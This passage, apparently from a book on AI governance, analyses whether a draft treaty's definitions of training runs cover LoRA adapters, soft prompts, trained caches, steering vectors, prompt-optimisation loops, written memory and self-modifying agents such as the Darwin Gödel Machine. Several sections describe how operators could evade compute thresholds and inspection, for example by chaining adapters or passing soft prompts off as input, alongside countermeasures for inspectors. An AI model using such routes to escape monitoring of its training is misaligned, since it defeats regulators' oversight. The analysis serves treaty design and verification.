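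The draft's clause about prompting is also contradictory when applied to adapters. LoRA is a kind of post-training, so it counts as a method used to create frontier models, but it also falls under the clause's exclusion because it leaves the trained model's parameters unchanged. Under the book's version of the treaty, a laboratory could claim that the exclusion allowed it to research better adapters. Limiting the exclusion to methods that train no parameters would prevent this.

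### Separate, merged and swapped adapters

An operator can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the base model by computing W + BA once and storing the result. Merging makes the model slightly faster to run, and subtracting BA recovers W. Merging also changes the hash of the model's file.

If the weight-update test applied only to the base weights, it would give absurd results. Hours spent training a separate adapter would not count as training, but merging it into the base weights would. Merging a rank-16 adapter takes 32 operations per weight, about as much arithmetic as processing sixteen tokens of text. A server that merged a different customer's adapter every few minutes would count as training all day, even though merging involves no learning.

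The choice between the two forms can also depend on software convenience. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that their text-generation program did not support, so they merged the adapter into the weights each time the model generated attempts and kept it separate for the training calculation. The legal status of their runs should not depend on this workaround.

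Many services keep adapters separate from the base model so that one server can hold a single copy of the base and apply a different adapter to each customer's requests. Inspectors would need a register of adapters as well as a hash of the base model. Rerunning a chosen job in a secure audit environment would also help them detect an undeclared adapter, since it would generally change the output.

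Customised adapters raise the question of adding up again. If a company trains a thousand of them at 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, the total is 2.8 × 10²³, nearly three times the Strict Post-training Threshold, although no customer's model has received more than a small fraction of the limit. The rule suggested earlier, which adds a run's compute to the training its starting parameters have already received, treats these adapters separately because each starts from the same base. If the company merges one adapter and trains the next on top of it, the two count together. Drafters would need to add that adapters also count together when a system applies several of them to the same request. (Some systems train a new adapter for a single request and then discard it, and phones can train small adapters locally.)

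### How much capability an adapter can add

Hu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on GPT-3 in 2021. With LoRA, they trained 4.7 million weights, equal to about 0.003% of the model's total. LoRA scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning, and 91.7% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 89.5%. Both tasks were narrow, and Hu and colleagues did not expect a low rank to be enough for every purpose, such as adapting a model to a language other than the one used in its pre-training.

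Thinking Machines Lab tested when adapters start to learn more slowly than full fine-tuning. It fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on examples of instruction-following and reasoning, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each case. High-rank adapters learned about as much per step as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then slowed down, apparently because they had no capacity left for new information. To match full fine-tuning, adapters also had to cover all the layers. Those attached only to the model's attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another, did worse.

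In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems. It had 3 million weights, about 0.04% of the 8 billion in the Llama model. The researchers had expected this because an attempt marked only right or wrong provides at most about one bit of information. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each therefore provide at most about 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of weights in the adapter. By the same reasoning, they predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the results of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning on 5.3 million attempts. Their own reinforcement-learning experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters, so they did not test the prediction on much larger ones.

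*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a project that used LoRA and reinforcement learning to substantially improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9.

Morris and colleagues went much further. Ordinary LoRA has a minimum size, since even at rank 1 it needs a row and a column of numbers for each matrix. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

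where U, Σ and V come from W itself and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training changes only the multipliers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many layers can share the same ones, so the whole adapter can shrink to a single number.

With 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school-level word problems from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers it reached 95%. Training on worked solutions instead gave only 83% and 84%. The jump from 76% probably overstates what the model learned, because a second experiment lists the same untrained model at 88.2%, a figure taken from other researchers. That experiment is more informative, as it covers six sets of mathematics problems, most of them harder:

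| Numbers trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to get the same result, and Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training.

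Other researchers found that very small adapters do badly. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than twelve kinds of adapter in reinforcement learning on mathematics, starting from a model that had already learned to reason. The model averaged 40.5% before this training, 44.9% after full fine-tuning, 42.5% with ordinary LoRA and 46.6% with a variant called DoRA. VeRA, which trains only scaling factors, reached 40.7%, and three other methods made the model much worse.

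Part of the disagreement may come from the experimental settings. Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method in their main comparison, whereas Morris and colleagues tuned it for each adapter size. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The starting models also differed, and a model that already reasons well may gain less from a small change. It seems that a suitable adapter can often match full fine-tuning on a narrow skill, but a tiny one does so only for some models and tasks.

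Adapters may also do less damage to a model's existing abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared the two methods after further training on 20 billion tokens of computer code. The fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on a measure of retained abilities, and the model with an adapter scored 0.617. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes this difference to the choice of learning rate. In its experiments on GPT-2, a small older model, full fine-tuning at a suitable learning rate learned more than LoRA and forgot less.

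### Exemptions based on the share of parameters trained

Exempting any run that trains less than, say, 1% of a model's parameters would be a mistake, even though so many companies train adapters. The rank-16 adapter in the earlier example trains 0.39% as many numbers as the matrix it modifies, but uses two-thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning and can provide much of the same improvement. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained numbers, both in total and as a percentage, to get close to the results of full fine-tuning, so the exemption would also become looser as models grew. *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a study of LoRA in reinforcement learning, likewise concludes that rank and the number of trained parameters are "incomplete descriptions of adaptation capacity".

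Measuring the share of weights that end up different would be no better. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning that was free to change every weight. Ignoring differences of up to 0.00001, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the best-known reasoning models, the figure was 86%. An exemption for runs that changed less than 15% of a model's weights would therefore have covered the reinforcement learning that produced it, but merging a small LoRA adapter into a model can alter nearly every weight.

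Developers could also design their runs to qualify. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two runs, this time freezing from the start the weights that hadn't changed originally, and got nearly identical models with slightly better average scores. They needed the original runs to identify which weights to freeze, but the weights that change overlap considerably between runs, so a developer might be able to guess many of them in advance.

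Developers could avoid a percentage limit on each run even more easily by training several adapters in succession. *ReLoRA* (2023) applies this technique to pre-training. The developer trains an adapter, merges it into the base, and repeats the process with a new one. *Investigating ReLoRA* (2025) explains that the combined change can have a higher rank than any single adapter allows. For example, two rank-16 changes can add up to one of rank 32. The largest experiment in *ReLoRA* used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 23 billion tokens, with ordinary training for the first part of the run. Thinking Machines Lab reports that single adapters still do worse than full training on datasets of pre-training size, but an exemption would give developers a strong incentive to improve the technique.

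The draft treaty already exempts runs below 10²² FLOP, so a parameter-share exemption would affect only larger runs, which the treaty is meant to monitor. The draft's thresholds, like the European one-third rule, measure compute, which works for adapters as long as inspectors count all of it. An operator who counted only the adapter's own weights would report about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter run, some 170 times less than the true figure.

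The MIRI wording already covers adapters, but the weight-update test needs a sentence saying that a model's weights include any weights added to it, whichever file the operator keeps them in. Both should also state that operations performed with frozen weights count towards the total when they are part of a training run.

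## Learned numbers outside the weights, from soft prompts to steering vectors

A developer can also improve a model without adding matrices to it, by training numbers that are supplied with the input, replace the key-value cache the model would compute from a text, or are added to its activations. In each case the model's file keeps its registered hash, and it is less obvious than with LoRA that anyone has trained a weight.

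### Soft prompts and prefix tuning

A language model turns each token into numbers by looking it up in an embedding table, a matrix of weights with one row per token. Anyone who writes a prompt can only choose among the existing rows. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors (lists of numbers) that need not match any row. If P holds the p vectors of the soft prompt and X the n vectors of the user's text, the model processes

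[P; X]

which is a single matrix of p + n rows. Training sends the error back through the frozen model and changes only P.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tested soft prompts on T5, a family of Google models with 77 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained a separate soft prompt for each of eight English comprehension tasks, using 30,000 steps of 32 examples each. For the largest model, a prompt of 100 vectors contained 409,600 numbers, or 0.004% of the model's parameter count, and did as well as fine-tuning all 11 billion weights. On smaller models, soft prompts fell further short of fine-tuning. Even so, a 783-million-parameter T5 model with a soft prompt beat GPT-3, which was over 220 times larger and used written prompts.

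If each example had 300 tokens, training one of the largest prompts took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 800 times less than the Monitored Threshold. As with LoRA, almost all of this arithmetic involves the frozen weights.

Prefix tuning is an earlier and larger version of the same idea. It places learned vectors before the input at every layer. Lester and colleagues put the size of these vectors at between 0.1% and 1% of the model's parameter count.

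### Trained caches

As a model reads, its attention layers compute two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it multiplies that token's query vector q by each earlier key to set how much each earlier value contributes. Leaving out a scaling factor, the result is

y = Σ exp(q·kⱼ)vⱼ / Σ exp(q·kⱼ)

Servers store the keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. An ordinary cache consists of activations, which the server can discard and recompute from the text. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs an 84-gigabyte cache for a text of 128,000 tokens.

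Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replaced the ordinary cache of a long document with a smaller one that they trained by gradient descent, while all the model's weights stayed frozen. A trained cache contains

L × p × d × 2

numbers, where L is the number of layers, p is the number of token positions it occupies and d is the length of each key and value. With 32 layers, 2,048 positions and a length of 1,024, which is about right for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, that makes 134 million numbers, or 1.7% of the model's own total.

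The model produces training material by generating questions and answers about one piece of the document at a time. The training program then adjusts the cache until the model gives nearly the same next-token probabilities with the cache as it did with the piece of text in its context.

In the hardest test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to translate into English from Kalamang, a language with little written material, using a 484,000-token textbook. The model's context window holds only 128,000 tokens. With a trained cache of the whole book, the model scored 11 points higher on a measure of overlap with reference translations than with as much of the book as would fit in the window. Averaged over all the benchmarks, trained caches performed as well as putting the text in the window and used 38.6 times less memory.

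Training a cache took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, which could perform at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time. The results kept improving with more training, so an operator with a bigger budget would have a reason to train longer. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) applies the method to large collections of documents.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on the same material. On the translation test, a cache beat an adapter of similar size by 4.5 points. Larger adapters damaged the model's general knowledge, cutting its score on a standard test from 54.7% to 45.3%, while larger caches cut it only to 54.3%. A treaty that covered adapters but exempted caches would therefore encourage developers to use the method that worked better for this purpose.

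### Steering vectors

To steer a model, software adds a vector v to the activations h at some layer, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

The usual way to obtain v is to run the model on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that lack it, then subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h for texts with the behaviour) − mean(h for texts without it)

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 texts of each sort. For a model with 8 billion parameters, v typically has 4,096 numbers. If the texts are 200 tokens long, computing v takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, all in forward passes, with no loss, gradient or optimizer.

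Vectors made this way have had modest effects on reasoning. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired each model's own attempts at 160 mathematics problems with correct solutions by GPT-5.1 and averaged the differences in activations. They used 60 more problems to choose the layer and the strength, and tested the result on another 280. Qwen3-8B improved from 81.4% to 83.9%, a Gemma model stayed at 50.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 48.6% to 46.1%. Steering was also much less effective than written instructions at making models follow simple rules, such as writing in lowercase. The best steering method for each model succeeded 28% to 39% of the time, compared with 90% to 96% for a written instruction.

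Developers can also train steering vectors. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues added one vector to each layer and trained the vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, this meant training about 131,000 numbers. The model's score on school-level word problems rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as with full fine-tuning. Across sixteen combinations of model, training set and test set, steering scored between 6.9 points below and 7.9 points above full fine-tuning.

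Some of this gain may be superficial. The same Llama model went from 32.5% to 50.8% after training on harder problems, but Cai and colleagues measured 48.6% for it without steering on problems from the same collection. The training rewarded correct answers only if they were in a particular format, so part of the gain may come from learning that format.

### Whether the definitions cover these numbers

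A literal reading of the weight-update test covers none of these techniques, because they don't change the model's original weights. Under the broader MIRI draft, anything that specifies how information propagates through a network is a parameter, but only a process that optimizes parameters is a training run.

| Learned numbers | Does an optimizer adjust them? | Do they specify how information propagates? | Is making them a training run under the MIRI draft? |
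|---|---|---|---|
| Trained steering vector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained cache | Yes | Yes, in effect | Probably |
| Soft prompt | Yes | Disputable | Unclear |
| Computed steering vector | No | Yes | Probably not |

Trained steering vectors are the easiest case to classify, because Sinii and colleagues describe theirs as biases, and biases are one of the draft's two examples of parameters.

A computed steering vector does the same job in the same place, but nobody has optimized it. An average does minimize the total squared distance from the data, but if an inspector counted computing one as optimization, every average would be training. The inspector would have a stronger argument in the 60 problems that Cai and colleagues used to choose a layer and a strength, since the draft also covers "other search/learning methods", though that search set only two numbers. The weight-update test does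 worse here because, as with merged adapters, its result depends on whether the operator writes the vector into the model's file.

The attention formula supports reading "weights" broadly enough to include trained caches. The layer multiplies the query q by the stored keys and uses the results to weight the stored values. Once training has fixed those keys and values for every request, they work much like two weight matrices. An optimizer set them, and they persist between requests, as LoRA's matrices A and B do.

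Soft prompts are harder to classify. Lester and colleagues write that adapters modify the function a network applies to its input, while prompt tuning leaves the function fixed and adds to the input. An operator would quote this, along with the draft's exclusion for prompting, to argue that prompt tuning isn't training. But the same paper also describes the prompt as a fixed string of special tokens whose embeddings change during training, and embeddings are ordinarily rows of a weight matrix. The arithmetic is identical under both descriptions, so the operator could choose the legal result by choosing where the software stores the numbers.

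Another reason to treat soft prompts and trained caches alike is that, in most chatbots, a soft prompt at the start of the input produces a fixed cache. Each token affects only the tokens after it, so the soft prompt produces the same keys and values for every request. An ordinary written instruction at the start also produces a fixed cache, so drafters have to distinguish training from prompting by whether somebody optimized the numbers, not by whether something affects the flow of information.

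Inspectors would also need to adjust their checks, because an operator could submit a soft prompt or a trained cache to the audit environment as part of a job's input, and the rerun would match the original run. Existing server software can also load trained caches into the same memory slots as ordinary ones. An inspector could find soft prompts by checking that every input vector is a row of the registered embedding table, and trained caches by recomputing each stored cache from the text it supposedly represents. An ordinary cache would match the recomputed one, apart from small rounding differences.

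### Verifiers and routers

Many systems combine a frozen model with other trained components, such as a verifier that scores several answers so the system can return the best one, or a router that selects which model or steering vector to use for a request. When these components are neural networks, they have their own weights, so training them is training under both definitions, though it is difficult to decide how to count it.

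Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, show how much the choice of vector can matter. They trained between 5 and 15 steering vectors for a base model, along with a small network that set their strength. A classifier chose which vector to apply based on a reasoning model's activations. Where the reasoning model had learned by reinforcement learning, the combination recovered about 76% of its advantage over the base model on mathematics problems, while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. Where it had learned by imitating another model's solutions, the combination recovered 11%. The reasoning model has to run alongside the base model throughout, so this isn't an efficient way to get a better model. A router that learned to choose vectors by itself would be more of a concern. Cai and colleagues mention one, called RISER, which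 learns from rewards to combine reasoning vectors for each input.

Drafters could stop an operator from dividing its training among a router, a verifier and a set of vectors by extending the rule suggested for adapters, so that all trained components a system applies to the same request count together. The rule should also cover trained caches, because Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a model can answer questions about two documents when a server simply joins their separately trained caches.

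The compute used to train a verifier would then count toward the total of every model it was used with. This seems tolerable for small verifiers. For a large verifier that many companies share, drafters might prefer to count the compute only if the developer trained the verifier for use with a particular model, although inspectors would again have to determine the developer's purpose.

### Covering any learned stored numbers

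Drafters could avoid arguing about each technique by defining parameters as any stored numbers that are learned from data and used when the model runs. The numbers would then still count as parameters if an operator moved them from a weight file to a prompt or a cache.

This wording could also cover search indexes. Many search services run each document through a neural network, store the resulting vector, and later find the vectors closest to a user's question. These vectors come from data, and a chatbot may use them whenever it looks something up. Indexing a trillion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the Monitored Threshold, so a search company might need approval to refresh its index. The wording could also cover ordinary caches of popular documents, tables of word frequencies and saved user preferences, though most of these would fall far below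 the threshold. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

Most of this over-inclusion comes from the word "learned". If it means only "derived from data", it covers the whole index. If it means that a process adjusts the numbers to improve a system's results, it excludes the document vectors, because they are outputs of forward passes. (Some indexes also group their vectors with an algorithm that adjusts the centre of each group, but this usually takes little compute.) The narrower meaning also excludes computed steering vectors. On present evidence this exclusion matters little, since computing a million of them would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and their measured effect on reasoning is slight. Drafters would have to reconsider if someone found a way to get large gains from vectors computed by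 subtraction alone.

The MIRI draft could keep "optimizes" and extend its explanation of parameters to any stored numbers that a system reuses when it runs, whether they act as weights, inputs, cached keys and values, or additions to activations. The weight-update test would need to cover the same numbers, and to count creating them by optimization as well as changing existing ones. The explanation should exclude ordinary text, which software can also optimize.

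## Agents that improve while their weights stay fixed

The weight-update test is weakest on prompts, notes and program code, which can make a system much better at its work while every weight stays the same. Most of the evidence comes from agents, language models that work through a task in many steps, for example by searching the web or running code. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, supplies prompts and tools, keeps notes and decides when to call the model again. A developer can change any of this in an afternoon without altering the weights.

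### More computation, tools and memory

The simplest way to improve a frozen model is to spend more computation on each problem. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ᵏ

For twenty attempts this is 88%. The system also needs a way to recognise the right answer, such as running a program against a set of tests, and it uses twenty times as much compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a popular model of the trade-off between training and inference compute, in which performance stays the same if training compute doubles while inference compute halves. Under that model, inference has the same diminishing returns as training.

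Tools can help as much as extra attempts. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The model scored 68.6% on the 2024 problems and 52.9% on the 2025 problems. When a scaffold let it write and run code as it worked, the scores rose to 80.0% and 67.9%.

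A scaffold can also save notes from one task and load them for the next. Some scaffolds use a model to revise the notes, the prompts or their own code.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues pointed out this problem for regulators early, in 2023. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reviewed published methods and estimated how much additional training compute would have given the same improvement as each one. For most methods it was more than five times the original amount, and for some more than twenty times. Some of the methods included a little fine-tuning, so the weight-update test would cover them. The models of 2023 are also now several generations old.

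### How a prompt-optimization loop works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated the work of improving a prompt. Their program starts with a simple prompt, a set of example tasks and a budget of attempts. It holds back some of the examples to compare prompts, and then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool of those found so far. Only prompts that lead on at least one of the held-back examples are eligible, and those that lead on more examples have a higher chance.
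2. The system attempts a few tasks with this prompt, and the program records its reasoning and its use of tools.
3. An evaluator scores the attempts and, where possible, explains the score in words, for example by passing on an error message.
4. A language model reads the prompt, the records and the feedback, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
5. The system attempts the same tasks with the revised prompt. If the average score improves, the new prompt joins the pool and the program tests it on the held-back examples.

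When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the highest average score on the held-back examples. The loop resembles the training step described earlier, but it uses a written diagnosis instead of a gradient and changes the prompt instead of the weights.

For one question-answering task, the starting prompt contained only an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary. The finished prompt was a page of advice. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a parish and the question is about the wider region, the next search should name the region.

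Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO (weights change) | GEPA (weights fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
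| Following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating work without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other mathematics problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, although GRPO gained more than twice as much on AIME. The comparison may overstate GEPA's advantage, because GRPO learned only from scores while GEPA also had written feedback. In addition, a GRPO run that gained only one point in 24,000 attempts may have had poor settings. The GRPO runs in the table trained LoRA adapters, but full fine-tuning gave a similar result.

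If each attempt took 10,000 tokens, GEPA's average of 3,936 attempts would have used about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is about 1/16,000 of the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP.

### Written lessons as memory

In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), a model builds up a long list of short entries, such as strategies and common mistakes. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into entries, which ordinary software merges into the list. All three roles use the same DeepSeek model, so a stronger model cannot pass its knowledge to a weaker one.

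On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated email and other apps, the average score rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. It still reached 57.2% when the reviewing copy did not see the correct answers and had to rely on signs such as whether the code ran. On two tests of financial analysis, the average rose from 69.1% to 81.9%. The method depends on good feedback. On one financial test, the score fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the agent updated its list as it went without seeing correct answers.

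An older method, in which the model rewrites its whole memory at each step, shows that the improvement is stored in the memory. With the same weights throughout, the agent scored 63.7% without a memory and 66.7% after 60 steps, when the memory held 18,282 tokens. At the next step the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%.

Training-Free GRPO, the method that Cai, Cai and colleagues tested on AIME, copies reinforcement learning more closely. Ordinary GRPO makes a group of attempts at each problem and gives attempt i the value

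Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of five attempts succeed, each success has a value of about +1.22 and each failure −0.82, and these values guide the weight update. Training-Free GRPO makes the same group of attempts but asks the model to explain in words why some succeeded and others failed. It then adds, deletes or edits entries in a library of lessons, which becomes part of the prompt.

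After three passes through 100 practice problems, the DeepSeek model with code tools improved its score from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024 and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. The run processed about 45 million tokens and cost $18. Even if every token used all 671 billion weights, the run would have used only 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1% of the Monitored Threshold.

Cai, Cai and colleagues contrast the $18 with about $10,000 for a reinforcement-learning run on a model with 32 billion weights, which ended with lower scores. But the DeepSeek model was already ahead before it learned anything. On models of similar size, changing the weights raised scores far more than written lessons did. Reinforcement learning raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from 29.6% to 67.0% on AIME 2024, while written lessons raised a newer Qwen model of the same size from 29.1% to 33.5%.

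### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) went beyond prompts and had coding agents modify their own code while the underlying language models stayed frozen. It started with a simple agent that had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the program chose an agent from an archive, usually one that scored well and had few descendants. The agent studied records of its failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The program then tested the new version on programming tasks and archived it if it could still edit code.

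On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix faults in real software, the best agent scored 50.0%, compared with 20.0% for the first. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools. They had also started making several attempts and having a model choose the best, so part of the gain came from additional inference.

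Searching through 80 versions also favours those that scored well by chance. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full set. The search started from a deliberately basic agent, which left plenty of room for improvement. Even so, the agents seem to have become better at making improvements, since progress soon slowed when the researchers had the original agent write every new version.

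One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Later systems have extended its method. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a problem, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes other systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

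### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 its organiser, ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other, the Provider Adapter.

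With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories into summaries. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result with the standard harness. The best adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

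OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and summaries raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so they had learned to use information that the standard harness left out.

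Comparisons between models can go wrong for the same reason. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness.

### Drawing out ability or adding it

Defenders of training limits can argue that all these methods only draw out abilities that training already put into the weights. If so, a treaty that limits training still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Critics can reply that a system that practises, stores lessons and improves is learning, whether the lessons are in its weights or in a text file.

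The ARC-AGI-3 comparison favours the defenders, since the adapter taught Astra nothing about the games and only let it use its memory as it had during training. Weak models also seem to gain less from practice. Training-Free GRPO failed to help an older 32-billion-weight reasoning model with web searches. The model's score fell from 27.5% to 25.5%, a difference of one question on a 51-question test. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) found that learned text loses some of its value when it is moved from a strong model to a weak one. The underlying model also limits what the Darwin Gödel Machine can do, as its creators accept.

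But other experiments are hard to explain as only drawing out abilities the model already had. Cai, Cai and colleagues asked the DeepSeek model to write the same number of tips without practising first, and these tips did not help. The useful lessons came from attempting problems for which the researchers supplied the answers, so these lessons contained information the model could not produce on request.

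In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write programs for a new type of AMD chip. With up to ten rounds of correction, its programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. GEPA then revised the prompts using feedback that could include passages from technical manuals. A single prompt produced this way raised the figure to 26.85%, even though the agent could no longer look anything up. Agrawal and colleagues call these results early, but the prompt probably contained knowledge that the model lacked.

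If a method merely corrected one model's quirks, its results should be of little use to another model. In fact many of the gains transfer:

| What the researchers transferred | New setting | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA prompts written for Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini, six tasks | 53.0 | 62.0 |
| Agent developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench | 19.0 | 59.5 |
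| The same agent | o3-mini, SWE-bench | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Agent developed on SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Agent developed on Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The borrowed prompts improved GPT-4.1 Mini about three-quarters as much as prompts written for it did. Text and code can therefore hold skills useful to many models, and a developer can copy them at almost no cost.

Transfer between different kinds of task is much less certain. SWE-bench and Polyglot are both programming tests, and better editing tools help with any programming. Training-Free GRPO used one library of lessons for mathematics and another for web searches, and its experiments do not show whether either library helps with the other task. None of these experiments produced the broad improvement that developers expect from training a larger model.

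Memory may also have practical limits. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, considers whether a model could fit six months of work experience into its context window, the text it can read at once. It concludes that lasting learning has to go back into the weights because a store that grows with every user would become unmanageable. An ordinary key-value cache grows in proportion to the text, so ten million tokens would need about 78 times as much memory as 128,000. But an agent can keep its notes in files and read only those it needs.

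On this evidence, written memory adds capability, mostly as knowledge and techniques for particular kinds of work. The model determines how much use it can make of them. Limits on training therefore still matter, but they don't fully determine what a system can do, and nobody knows how much more existing models could do with better scaffolds.

### What a treaty could do about the gap

The weight-update test covers none of these methods, unless the parties accept a theory that treats reading a prompt as an implicit weight update. The MIRI draft probably doesn't cover them either, because its examples of parameters are weights and biases. However, GEPA is a search that optimizes something, and Agrawal and colleagues count prompts among a system's "learnable parameters". An inspector would also have trouble detecting such a run, because the chips perform only inference and the lessons are stored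 in the operator's private files.

Counting prompts as parameters would achieve little, because the GEPA and Training-Free GRPO runs used too little compute to reach any threshold in the draft.

Governments could limit inference as well as training. *Beyond Training* describes a growing view among researchers that training thresholds are useful for deciding which models need attention but can't work without separate rules for inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring capability roughly by a weighted sum of logarithms:

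a log(training compute) + b log(inference compute)

If both kinds of compute are weighted equally, a hundredfold increase in either would count the same. A rule based on this sum would catch an operator who made a million attempts at one problem. But it would miss a better harness, and could even rate the better system as less capable, because Astra got its higher score with fewer tokens.

A treaty could instead cover scaffolds by requiring operators to register the prompts, tools and memory used with each model. Inspectors can read text and code much more easily than weights, and the Darwin Gödel Machine already records every change. But an agent's memory may change after each task and may contain customers' secrets. Davidson and colleagues warned that a wide range of people can make such improvements. Inspectors could not follow all of them, so registration seems workable only for large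 operators that use automatic optimization.

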